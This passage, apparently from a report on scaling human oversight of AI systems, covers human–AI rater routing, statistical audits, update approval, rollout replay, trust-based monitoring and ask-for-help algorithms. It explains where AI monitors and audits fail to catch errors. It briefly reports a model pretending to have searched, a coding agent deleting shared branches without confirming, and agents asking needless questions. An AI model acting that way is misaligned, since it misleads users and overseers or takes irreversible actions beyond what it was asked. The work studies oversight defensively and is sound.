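Jain and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.62 because it was among the best on the sentences they also used to measure accuracy. This probably inflates the gain a little, but a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. When the team later collected new ratings from more practiced people, the same threshold gave 90.3% accuracy.

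### Eight tasks closer to AI oversight

In October 2026, Shi, Christ and colleagues reported a much larger test in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 Prolific raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. For some items, raters judged whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or whether an AI agent was behaving suspiciously. Other items tested factual and cultural knowledge, reasoning, bias, and the ability to tell which of two replies a user had preferred.

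Three people judged each item without help, and their most common answer counted. The AI raters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which answered each item five times. People and Sonnet were about equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%, but they often failed on different items:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

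A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever either source had it, and so reach 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0% accuracy. It would do better if the two sources' errors were unrelated, because both would then be wrong on only 13% of items instead of 22%.

The real routers fell far short of 78%. Shi and colleagues tried three rules. One used a threshold on the AI's confidence, one picked whichever source was more confident, and one used both confidence scores to predict which source would be right. They combined these with different datasets, AI raters, confidence measures and forms of AI help, which made 260 configurations. Even when they chose the best rule for each configuration after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of people alone or AI alone, whichever was higher.

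That is a demanding comparison, because a developer may not know in advance which source is better at a task. On the household robot tasks, people scored 84.7% and Sonnet 78.3%. Threshold routing scored 78.9%, slightly better than Sonnet but well below people alone.

Routing was slightly more accurate than the AI alone. Over all 3,163 test items, the threshold rule raised accuracy from 67.0% to 67.8% with Sonnet and from 64.9% to 65.1% with Gemini. It sent 9.6% of items to people with Sonnet and 1.7% with Gemini. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the rule that used both confidence scores raised accuracy with Sonnet to 68.0%, which was a significant gain.

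### Why confidence picked the wrong items

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

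Suppose an AI rater gives four right answers with 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% confidence, and two wrong answers with 85% and 55%. The right answer has the higher confidence in six of the eight possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. If people checked only the answers below 70% confidence, they would review one wrong answer and one right one, and would miss the error at 85%.

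Shi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. Rescaling the scores so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time does not necessarily help. A rater that reports 65% confidence on every item and is right 65% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a router can't use its confidence to choose which items to send to people.

People also don't necessarily do better than an AI on items where it is unsure. Shi and colleagues looked at items where no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. When people and Sonnet disagreed on these items, people were right in 33 of 50 cases on cultural questions but only 11 of 28 on reasoning problems.

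*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) had earlier found the same problem. Routing items between GPT-5-mini and Prolific raters raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, with at least 93% of items left to the AI. On a test set of 122 items chosen for the AI's low confidence, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and the human majority 35.2%. Many of these items were hard for both humans and the AI. On the three datasets about deception, the AI's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5.

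Confident mistakes may be the more serious problem for oversight. Shi and colleagues found 39 unsafe household robot tasks that people judged correctly but Sonnet got wrong all five times. A router that relies on agreement between answers will never send such tasks to people. The researchers also had a language model read each question and decide who should answer it. On the three datasets about deception and unsafe actions, this method and the agreement method missed the same 59% or so of the errors that people could have corrected. On the other five datasets, the shared misses were only 3% to 4%.

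An AI judge's high confidence can be almost useless as a sign of accuracy. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested JEV, a fast and inexpensive AI judge, on labeling text for empathy. JEV reported at least 90% confidence on 78% of items, but only 38% of those labels were right.

### When AI help makes people less useful

A developer might try to improve human ratings by showing raters the AI's work. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. On items Sonnet got wrong by itself, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. On items Sonnet got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points.

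The two effects almost cancel:

- 65.3% of items × 7.3 points = a gain of 4.8 points
- 34.7% of items × 16.1 points = a loss of 5.6 points

People's overall accuracy therefore fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, and a developer who looked only at that number would not notice that people were catching far fewer of the AI's errors. With help, people could correct Sonnet on about 7% of all items instead of 12.7%, which lowers the highest accuracy a perfect router could reach from 78% to about 72%.

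The effect was similar when Gemini instead helped by dividing each task into smaller questions and filling in the answers it was confident about. People's overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

In one item, for example, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then told its manager about the tips. All three unassisted raters correctly said the message was not deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included both answers, with arguments for each. All three assisted raters chose the wrong answer, and they were less confident on average than the unassisted raters.

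These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the whole decline, because the records don't show that Shi and colleagues assigned raters to conditions at random. But Jain and colleagues found the same pattern in separate groups of raters. They tested nine kinds of help on sentences their AI rater was unsure about. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did significantly worse on sentences the AI had misjudged. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not fix this.

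Showing people only search results and selected quotations worked better, raising individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%. People did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong, perhaps because they still had to reach their own verdict. In a follow-up with more ratings per sentence, this kind of help brought the whole routing system's accuracy to 91.3%.

Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In the final round, raters did better even without help, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

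AI help can still be worthwhile when the AI is usually right. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a legal task in which the AI did better than unassisted people on every requirement. People who used it caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from following its correct advice than they lost from following its bad advice. Routing removes this advantage because it deliberately gives people the items the AI most often gets wrong. A developer should therefore test any form of help on those items, not on a typical sample.

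### How far the two studies disagree

The tasks in the larger study were hard partly by design. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than 40 benchmarks and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%. The DeepMind task, on which the AI scored 87.7%, would probably have been excluded as too easy. Selecting hard tasks leaves people more errors to correct, but it also removes tasks with many easy items that an AI gets right with high confidence. Such items make the AI's confidence a better guide to which answers are correct. The study's result is therefore a poor forecast for a service where most episodes are routine.

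The DeepMind study had advantages that a developer may lack. It covered one task, used an AI rater built for that task, and based each confidence score on about 33 usable attempts. Shi and colleagues used five attempts or the model's stated confidence, and set their thresholds on separate data. The DeepMind rater is now an old model, and a stronger one would probably leave people fewer errors to correct.

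The results look more similar when the tasks are similar. One of Shi and colleagues' datasets contains factual questions that require web searches. Sonnet scored 81.2% on it, people scored 80.4%, and routing between them scored up to 86.2%. Gemini scored 89.2% alone, and routing changed that by less than a percentage point either way. On the deception dataset, people and Sonnet each scored about 47%. A perfect router would have scored 61.5%, but the best real one scored only 48.0%.

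Routing therefore seems most promising where a person can look up the answer and the AI is not already much more accurate than the person. The evidence that routing helps is much weaker when the task is to judge whether an AI system is deceptive or unsafe, even though people could correct many of the AI's errors on that task.

### Where to spend expert hours

Neither study sent the unsure items to experts. A specialist might do much better than a Prolific rater on a difficult medical or programming question, so using experts could produce larger gains than the small ones these studies found. To find out, a developer could have experts judge a few hundred unsure items without seeing the AI's verdicts, then compare the experts' and the AI's verdicts with those of a larger panel. If the experts are no more accurate than the AI, sending them more of these items would waste their time.

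The case for human labels is stronger when the question is what people prefer, because their answers then define what is correct. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label pairs of texts and trained a reward model on those labels. People then corrected labels that fit the reward model's scores poorly. With human labels for 6% to 7% of the pairs, the dataset was about as accurate as one labeled entirely by people.

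A stronger AI can also judge some of the uncertain items before they reach an expert. Li and colleagues had JEV compare pairs of replies, at about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, and sent the 31% of pairs where its judgment was uncertain to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two new and harder sets of tasks, matching GPT-6's accuracy required sending it 74% of pairs.

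Human labels were still useful for setting the threshold. With about 100 labels from the task at hand, the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy was about 5% under a cautious rule for choosing the threshold, compared with about 45% when choosing the threshold that looked best on those labels. Collecting 100 labels takes far less work than reviewing every uncertain item.

But a second AI may repeat the first one's mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' test, a perfect router between Sonnet and Gemini would have reached 74.9%, while one between either model and people would have reached 78.1% to 79.1%. Although people were less accurate overall, they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

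Some expert hours should also go to items the AI is confident about. In the DeepMind study, about one in 13 confident verdicts was wrong, compared with two in five unsure ones. At those rates, experts who labeled 800 unsure sentences and 200 random confident ones would find about 316 errors in the first group and 15 in the second. Finding an error among the confident verdicts takes about five times as many labels, but those verdicts contained more than half of the AI's errors. Labeling randomly chosen items can also help correct the AI rater's average error, which labeling only the unsure items cannot do.

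## Estimating how well agents behave from a partly labeled sample

Routing is meant to get the right verdict on each item, but a developer often needs only an average, such as the share of episodes in which an agent fails. The developer can then use a random sample of human labels to estimate how far the AI rater's mistakes shift that average, without having to find each mistake.

### Correcting the AI rater's average

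Let a label be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. An AI rater labels all N episodes, and people label m of them, chosen at random, without seeing the AI's verdicts. The corrected estimate is

failure rate = (average AI label over all N episodes) + (average of human label − AI label over the m episodes)

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Suppose the AI rater flags 5.4% of 10 million episodes, and people label 1,600 of them. Among those 1,600, the AI flagged ten episodes that people passed and missed six that people called failures. The average difference between the human and AI labels is (6 − 10)/1,600, or −0.25 percentage points. Adding this to 5.4% gives a corrected failure rate of 5.15%.

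The estimate is unbiased however poor the AI rater is. Because the sample is random, the average gap between its human and AI labels equals, in expectation, the average gap over all N episodes. Adding that gap to the AI's average cancels the AI labels and leaves the human average. If the AI rater passed every episode, the AI's average would be zero and the gap would be the failure rate that people found in the sample. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a related method with AI raters that all fail together on about 8% of items. The method's statistical guarantee still held because it depends on the random human audits, not on the raters' accuracy.

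A good AI rater reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% and the target standard error is 0.25 percentage points, which puts the estimate within about half a point of the truth 95% of the time.

- With people alone, the variance of one label is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so they need 0.0475/0.0025² = 7,600 labels.
- With an AI rater that is wrong on 1% of episodes, the difference is zero 99% of the time and ±1 otherwise. Its variance is about 0.01, so people need 0.01/0.0025² = 1,600 labels.

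At the invented price of $20 per label, the cost falls from $152,000 to $32,000.

### When the correction saves little

The saving disappears quickly as the AI rater gets worse. If it were wrong on 5% of episodes, the same precision would take about 8,000 human labels, slightly more than using people alone. If its ratings were coin flips, about 47,600 would be needed. The estimate would still be right on average, but more human labels would be needed to average out the noise from the AI's errors.

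*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) prevents this with a small change. It replaces the AI's verdict with a prediction of what a person would say, based on that verdict and on features of the episode such as its length. It fits the predictions to human labels, but never uses an episode's own label to predict that episode's outcome. If the AI's verdicts contain no information, the prediction is about 5% for every episode, and the method does roughly as well as using human labels alone.

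Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for the number of human ratings this kind of method needs. If people alone would need n* ratings, the number needed alongside AI ratings cannot fall below

n* × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human ratings and the predictions made from AI ratings. With ρ² = 0.7, a study that needs 200 human ratings can manage with 65 if the AI rates 2,000 items. Rating more items with AI would bring this down only to 60. In the 5% example, ρ² is about 0.8 if the AI's errors are evenly split, so the minimum is about 1,500 labels.

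The correction may help least with the most capable systems. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if an AI rater is no more accurate than the model it judges, no such correction can cut the number of human labels by more than half. The larger saving in the example is possible because the rater is wrong in 1% of episodes while the agent fails in 5%. A developer whose newest model is also its best available rater probably doesn't have a rater that is more accurate than the agent.

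Using fewer labels can also require more episodes. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents until there was 95% confidence that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure. Checking every session took 3,045 labels. Using a corrected AI rater reduced this to 896 labels but required 8,943 sessions. At $20 per label, the trade is worthwhile if an extra session costs less than about $7. In a deployed system, the sessions happen anyway, so running them adds no expense. Sending people only the cases where the AI was uncertain took 3,297 labels and 6,291 sessions, more of both than checking every session.

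### Why old calibration labels mislead

An AI rater's error rates, measured once, are unreliable for later agents if the rater's errors depend on what it reads. A rater may judge short runs well and long ones badly, or do worse on some kinds of task, and each agent produces a different mix of runs.

Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agent runs that experts had labeled. Three AI raters recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Longer runs have more steps to misread, but the analysis does not show that length itself caused the drop.

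In an invented example, an AI rater never passes a failed run and recognizes 85% of successful short runs. Agent A does only short runs and succeeds 60% of the time, so the rater passes 51% of its runs. Dividing by 0.85 gives the correct 60%. Agent B also succeeds 60% of the time, but half its successes are long runs, of which the rater recognizes only 35%. The rater therefore passes 36% of B's runs, and dividing by 0.85 gives 42%. B looks 18 points worse than A, although they succeed equally often. Retraining can create the same problem for a single agent if the new version takes longer to finish its tasks.

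Ameur and colleagues tried to fix this with separate error rates for 48 kinds of run, defined by length, type of task and number of tool calls. In their simulation, the average error in the estimated success rate was:

| Method | Human labels | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Reused calibration labels | 600 | 0.188 |
| Reused calibration labels | 4,800 | 0.077 |
| Random audit of the agent's own episodes | 12% of episodes | 0.018 to 0.020 |

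With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the new agent's episodes belonged to kinds of run with enough labels to measure the rater's errors. With 4,800 labels, 80% did. The random audit doesn't need this coverage because its labels come from the agent being evaluated.

These results show that the audit is more accurate, but not that it is cheaper. Ameur and colleagues do not report how many episodes the 12% came from, and their data were partly synthetic. Precision depends on the number of labels, so the 12% is not a target. If half of an agent's runs succeed, human labels on about 400 randomly chosen runs would estimate the success rate with an average error of roughly 0.02, without any AI rater.

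Using more AI raters doesn't remove the need for a human audit. If a rater recognizes 35% of successes on long runs and 85% on short ones, taking the majority of three independent attempts changes these rates to 28% and 94%, which widens the gap. Combining different AI raters can estimate success without human labels if their errors are unrelated. But in the simulation, this method's average error rose from 0.009 to 0.034 as three raters' errors became more correlated. With a random 10% human audit, the average error stayed at or below 0.010.

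### How to run the audit

An audit can label a larger share of the kinds of episode where AI ratings predict people's judgments poorly. In one of Kim's examples, ρ² is 0.8 for one group of 500 items and 0.3 for another. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes 94 labels, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. By the same formula, labeling equal shares of both would take about 101. Kim's largest reduction in labels compared with equal shares was 12.9%, and Ameur and colleagues found that uniform auditing had only 7.7% more variance than the best possible allocation. Because these gains are small and a plain random sample is harder to get wrong, random sampling is a reasonable default.

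Developers who check results continually need wider margins of error, because ordinary 95% intervals are meant for a single look at the data. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of 3,000 episodes each and recalculated the ordinary intervals after every episode. The intervals contained the true rate throughout in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to hold at every look, did so in 99.5%. A developer who stops an audit as soon as the result looks decisive needs a confidence sequence.

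### Full labels, comparisons and AI labels

People can also give cheaper judgments than full labels. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer with a fixed budget and two AI models that score every item for free. Instead of giving an item a full label, which is its true score, a person can compare the two AI scores and pick the one closer to the true score.

Comparisons are worth buying when

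price of a full label / price of a comparison > information from a full label / information from a comparison

Here "information" means how much a judgment adds to what the AI scores already provide. If a full label costs $20 and adds five times as much information as a comparison, comparisons at $2 are worth including because the price ratio is 10, which is more than five. At $5, the ratio is only 4, so comparisons no longer meet this condition.

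Comparisons can't replace full labels entirely. If the AI models score a message 15 and 17 for politeness and the true score is 10, a person will correctly pick 15 as the closer score, but that choice doesn't show that both scores are far too high. Dong and colleagues prove that the uncertainty of the estimate grows without limit as the share of full labels approaches zero, if full labels contain information that comparisons lack.

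Their method also decides which items get which kind of judgment. They tested it on 5,512 online requests, each scored for politeness by five people, to estimate how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe". For the same budget, it gave more precise estimates than buying only full labels, with or without the AI scores. But the test conditions were favorable, because Dong and colleagues calculated the comparisons from the human scores, so the comparisons contained no mistakes of their own, and because a full label cost 100 times as much as a comparison in the main result. Comparisons would save much less time for a reviewer who has to read a long agent run before comparing two scores.

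### More episodes or more raters

A developer with money for 1,000 judgments could have one person judge each of 1,000 episodes, or have five people judge each of 200. For an average, the first is better. If K people judge each episode and there are B judgments in total, the variance of the average is

(K × variance between episodes + variance between raters) / B

If the two variances are equal, using five raters per episode gives three times the variance of using one, for the same total number of ratings. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in practice. Rating more documents once each consistently gave more stable results than rating half as many twice.

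Each item needs more raters when the range of opinion matters. If one person in ten finds a reply offensive, there is a 73% chance that none of three raters will object, and a 35% chance that none of ten will. Google Research tested thousands of combinations of item numbers and raters per item in a simulator based on real ratings of toxicity, safety and similar questions. Adding items helped most when the goal was to compare models with the majority verdict, while capturing the range of opinion often took more than ten raters per item. About 1,000 judgments in total could give reproducible results if the balance of items and raters suited the question, but a poor balance could give unreliable results even with more judgments.

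*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also favors more responses per item for measures that take the full spread of answers into account. One careful judgment per episode is usually better for estimating a support chatbot's failure rate, but estimating whether its jokes offend people takes more than one judgment per episode.

### The cost of approving an update

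Each retrained model needs its own evaluation, so frequent updates require more evaluation. In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) study this problem for embodied agents, such as robots, that learn one task after another. An update had to raise the success rate on the newest task by at least five percentage points without lowering it by more than five on any earlier task.

They compared several ways to decide whether to adopt an update, using a simple simulator in which an agent pushes objects a set distance. The tests could use up to 2,000 episodes per update.

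| Rule | Updates adopted | Good opportunities missed | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict test | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |
| Paired test | 37.1% | 60.4% | 59.6% |
| Proxy alone | 87.1% | 10.0% | 98.4% |
| Adopt every update trained on new and old tasks | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The strict test allows for the widest possible variation in the results. With three comparisons, it needs 4,229 pairs of episodes for each one, even if the update changes nothing on the old tasks. Each pair has one episode from the old version and one from the new, both starting from the same situation, so the total is 25,374 episodes. A second strict test, which accounts for the measured variation, also led to no update being adopted at this budget.

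The paired test counts how often the two versions' outcomes differ. If an update made 5% of old episodes fail, the chance of seeing no such failure in 117 pairs would be 0.25%, so 117 pairs are enough for each old task when no outcome differs. Proving an improvement on the new task can take more pairs, which helps explain the many missed opportunities. In a separate comparison on one fixed series of updates, the paired test adopted 32% of the updates with a limit of 2,000 episodes and 89% with a limit of 20,000.

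The proxy is a learned model that predicts how well an update will do, much as an AI rater might. Of the 223 updates adopted using the proxy, six damaged earlier skills by more than the rules allowed. None of the 95 adopted using the paired test broke the rules.

Adopting every update that had trained on both old and new tasks worked best. About 6% of those updates improved the new task too little to meet the rules, but none damaged an old skill. This doesn't justify abandoning testing, because the tasks were simple, every update pool included an easy way to preserve old behavior, and large models may change in many more places at once. The result does show that a test can block every harmful update just by preventing the agent from learning.

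Having people label 2,000 episodes for each update at $20 an episode would cost $40,000 per approval, or $1.36 million a week at Cursor's pace of about 34 versions a week. The number of episodes required also grows with the number of protected skills and past attempts, since each additional test is another chance to approve a bad update by luck. With ten comparisons on the eighth attempt, testing an unchanged skill takes 222 pairs instead of 117.

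Comparing each update with the original model is also risky. In Ma and Wu's example, a skill rises from 30% success to 90% and then falls to 26%. The last version would pass because it is within five points of the first. Ma and Wu therefore make a new version the reference once the test confirms that it is at least as good as the current one.

A proxy becomes less reliable as developers choose among more candidates, because the candidate with the highest score is often the one whose score is most inflated. In a second simulation, Ma and Wu used an inaccurate proxy to choose among 256 candidates, and the predicted success rate of the chosen candidate was about 41 percentage points too high. Drawing new test cases from the same proxy made no difference, so only checks in the real environment could reveal the gap.

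### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI has tried a cheaper check on new chatbots. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, the same graders checked the new model's real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

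When a type of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the real product.

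The same graders measured both rates, so a close match between the rates is weak evidence that the graders were right. Williams and colleagues had validated their graders earlier, but they acknowledge that the method depends on the graders' accuracy. A human audit could test that accuracy, but because the behavior is so rare, reviewers would need to label a larger share of flagged replies than of unflagged ones and weight the results to correct for the difference.

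### Watching less as trust grows

A developer can check an agent less often after it has done well, instead of auditing a fixed share of episodes. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) use such a rule in simulations of agents that ask unnecessary questions. The overseer keeps a trust score t for each family of episodes, starting at 0.5, and watches each episode with probability 1 − t. Each watched episode without a fault raises t by 0.1, up to 0.95. If the overseer sees a fault, t resets to zero.

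After five clean checks in a row, the overseer watches only 5% of episodes. This saves attention, but new faults can go unnoticed for a long time. If an update then makes the agent fail in 5% of episodes, it will take 400 episodes on average before the overseer sees a failure. By then the agent will have failed about 20 times, and the overseer will have missed about 19 of those failures.

Resetting trust after a failure helps much more when failures are common. If an agent fails half the time, an overseer following this rule watches about 85% of episodes in the long run. If the agent fails 5% of the time, the overseer watches about 8% of episodes and misses about 92% of failures. Most of the models that Zavattari and colleagues studied asked a needless question on more than 80% of clear requests, so their experiments mainly involved frequent faults, which the rule catches easily.

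Their measure of the overseer's workload also makes missed failures look free:

burden = (episodes watched + 2 × interventions) / all episodes

An unseen failure adds nothing to the burden, so an overseer who misses more failures appears to have an easier job. Zavattari and colleagues therefore report total failures as well. They also found the measure unstable in samples of 30 episodes, where changing one verdict could alter the trust score and therefore which later episodes the overseer watched.

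The watched episodes can still give a fair estimate of the failure rate if the developer records the probability of watching each one and uses inverse-probability weighting. An episode watched at the maximum trust score then counts 20 times, however. The trust score should return to its starting value when a new version is released, because the clean record is from the previous version.

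## Asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

In the earlier example, reviewers needed about 3 million random labels to find a one-in-a-million failure. A simple rule gives the number for any other rate. If a failure has probability p in each episode, the chance that m random labels all miss it is (1 − p)^m, or about e^(−pm). This falls to 5% when pm is about 3. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure therefore takes about

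3/p labels

If a failure occurs once in 100,000 episodes, reviewers must label about 300,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of including at least one. At a hypothetical price of $20 per label, this would cost $6 million. If they label that many and find no failure, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, provided they would recognize a failure.

### What a screen can and can't find

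Software that flags suspicious episodes can make this search much cheaper. Suppose 10 million daily episodes include 100 failures, and the software flags 0.1% of all episodes and catches 80% of the failures. The 10,000 flagged episodes then contain 80 failures, or one in 125. Labeling about 375 of them, at a cost of $7,500, gives reviewers a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The other 20 failures are scattered among the 9.99 million episodes that passed the screen. Reviewers would need to label about 1.5 million random episodes, at a cost of $30 million, to have the same chance of seeing one of them. If the missed failures differ in kind from the flagged ones, fixing the flagged kind may not prevent the missed kind.

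If the first failure is a disaster, a screen that runs after the episode cannot prevent it, even if the screen is perfect. At 10 million episodes a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 episodes first happens after about 14 minutes on average, while carefully labeling one episode takes 15 minutes. Retraining cannot reverse the disaster, so the low-stakes bound excludes such cases.

In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The agent could have settled this by asking before the deletion, while labeling the episode afterward could only record the mistake.

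### When small risks multiply

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues study an agent that receives an input in each round and either acts or consults a mentor, who shows what they would do. "Catastrophe" means any irreparable harm, from a crashed vehicle to a serious medical error.

The payoff of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is the product of these payoffs. An agent with a payoff of 0.9999 in every round has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 rounds (0.9999^10,000), even though its average loss of 0.0001 per round would be excellent by the standards of most learning theory.

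Regret here is the mentor's product minus the agent's product. Plaut and colleagues want total regret, not just the average per round, to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, increases. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero.

The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people learn only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It has to learn from the mentor's answers and apply them to similar situations. This is safe under an assumption called local generalization. If the agent is in situation x and uses the mentor's answer for situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what the mentor's own answer for x would give by at most

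L × (distance between x and x′)

Here L is a constant, and each situation is a point described by n numbers. If L is 1 and two situations are 0.001 apart, using the answer from one in the other adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk.

### Why an agent can't simply ask less often

The paper shows that this assumption is not enough. For any algorithm whose rate of asking for help approaches zero, there are problems in which the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one.

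To prove it, Plaut and colleagues construct a problem with two possible actions and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. They cut this range into sections and choose the safe action independently for each one. The wrong action has no risk at the edges of a section and as much risk in the middle as local generalization allows. Since both actions are safe at the edges, an answer in one section can't be used to infer the safe action in the next.

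Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L equal to 1. The questions can cover at most 10% of the sections. In the rest, the agent has to guess, so it acts wrongly about 450,000 times. Each mistake adds an average of 0.000025 to the risk, and together they cut the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With 1,000 sections, the agent could ask once in each and then make no more mistakes. With a million, each mistake would carry so little risk that even an agent that was wrong every time would avoid catastrophe at least 60% of the time.

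### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar situations

That proof relies on a mentor whose advice changes too unpredictably for anyone to learn. The paper's positive result covers mentors whose policy comes from a learnable class, one that an ordinary algorithm could learn if catastrophe were impossible. For these mentors, both total regret and the fraction of the time the agent asks for help can approach zero.

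A class counts as learnable if it has a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the measure of flexibility used earlier for active learning, and the inputs don't cluster too tightly. It also counts as learnable, for any sequence of inputs, if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the inputs can force on the best learner. A finite Littlestone dimension is the stricter requirement on the class.

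The algorithm reuses the weights from the earlier filter example, applied to a finite set of policies that approximates the whole class. In each round, it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor, update the weights and select a policy that best fits the answer.
2. Otherwise, select a policy at random in proportion to the weights.
3. See what action the selected policy recommends, and find the most similar stored situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
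4. If that situation is too far away, ask the mentor, follow the answer and store it.
5. If it is close enough, take the recommended action.

Suppose an agent that manages files is about to delete one. It has to ask the mentor for help unless it has a similar case in which the mentor deleted a file. A similar case in which the mentor kept the file doesn't support deletion.

The random questions in step 1 limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the risk of each one. With n = 1 and L = 1, ignoring other constants and logarithms, an agent makes about T^(1/3) mistakes over T rounds, each adding at most T^(−2/3) to the risk. Over a million rounds, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001, for a total risk of at most about 1%. Over a billion rounds, it makes about 1,000 mistakes, each adding at most 0.000001, for a total of at most about 0.1%.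 The total risk falls despite the extra mistakes because the developer sets a stricter distance limit for the longer period.

### How slowly the questions become rarer

The theorem allows the number of questions to grow roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), so the share of rounds with a question falls as T^(−1/(4n+2)). Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) improved this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, where the share falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Without the constants, the two formulas give these shares:

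| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Paper | 10 million rounds | 10 billion rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2024 | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 2025 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 2024 | 68% | 58% |
| 10 | 2025 | 48% | 35% |
| 100 | 2024 | 96% | 94% |
| 100 | 2025 | 92% | 89% |

When ten numbers describe each situation, halving the share takes about 4.4 trillion times as many rounds under the earlier formula and 4.2 million times as many under the later one. The increase is this large because the agent needs stored answers close to almost anything it might encounter. If "close" means within a tenth of the range, it takes about ten answers to cover a line, 100 to cover a square, and 10 billion to cover a ten-dimensional space.

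These bounds are upper limits for difficult cases, so a real agent might ask for help much less often. The agent in the theorem also starts with no knowledge, while most deployed systems would have an initial set of examples. Plaut and colleagues expect that such a set could improve the bounds significantly. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it takes too much computation.

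The 2025 paper also answers whether an agent can do useful work while avoiding catastrophe, which the earlier paper left open. Its agent gets one attempt, without resets, in a world where a bad action can make its situation permanently worse. The paper proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's. This requires no new algorithm because the original guarantee holds for every possible definition of catastrophe at once, including one that counts ending up in a situation the mentor would have avoided because it yields less reward.

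### Depending on the mentor

The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it is only reassuring if the mentor is very safe. A mentor with a 0.01% risk per decision has a 37% chance of making 10,000 decisions without an irreversible mistake, the same as the agent in the earlier example, yet an agent that copied this mentor perfectly would have no regret. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such person exists. The crowd workers in Shi and colleagues' study fell far short of this standard, scoring 84.7% on the household robot tasks.

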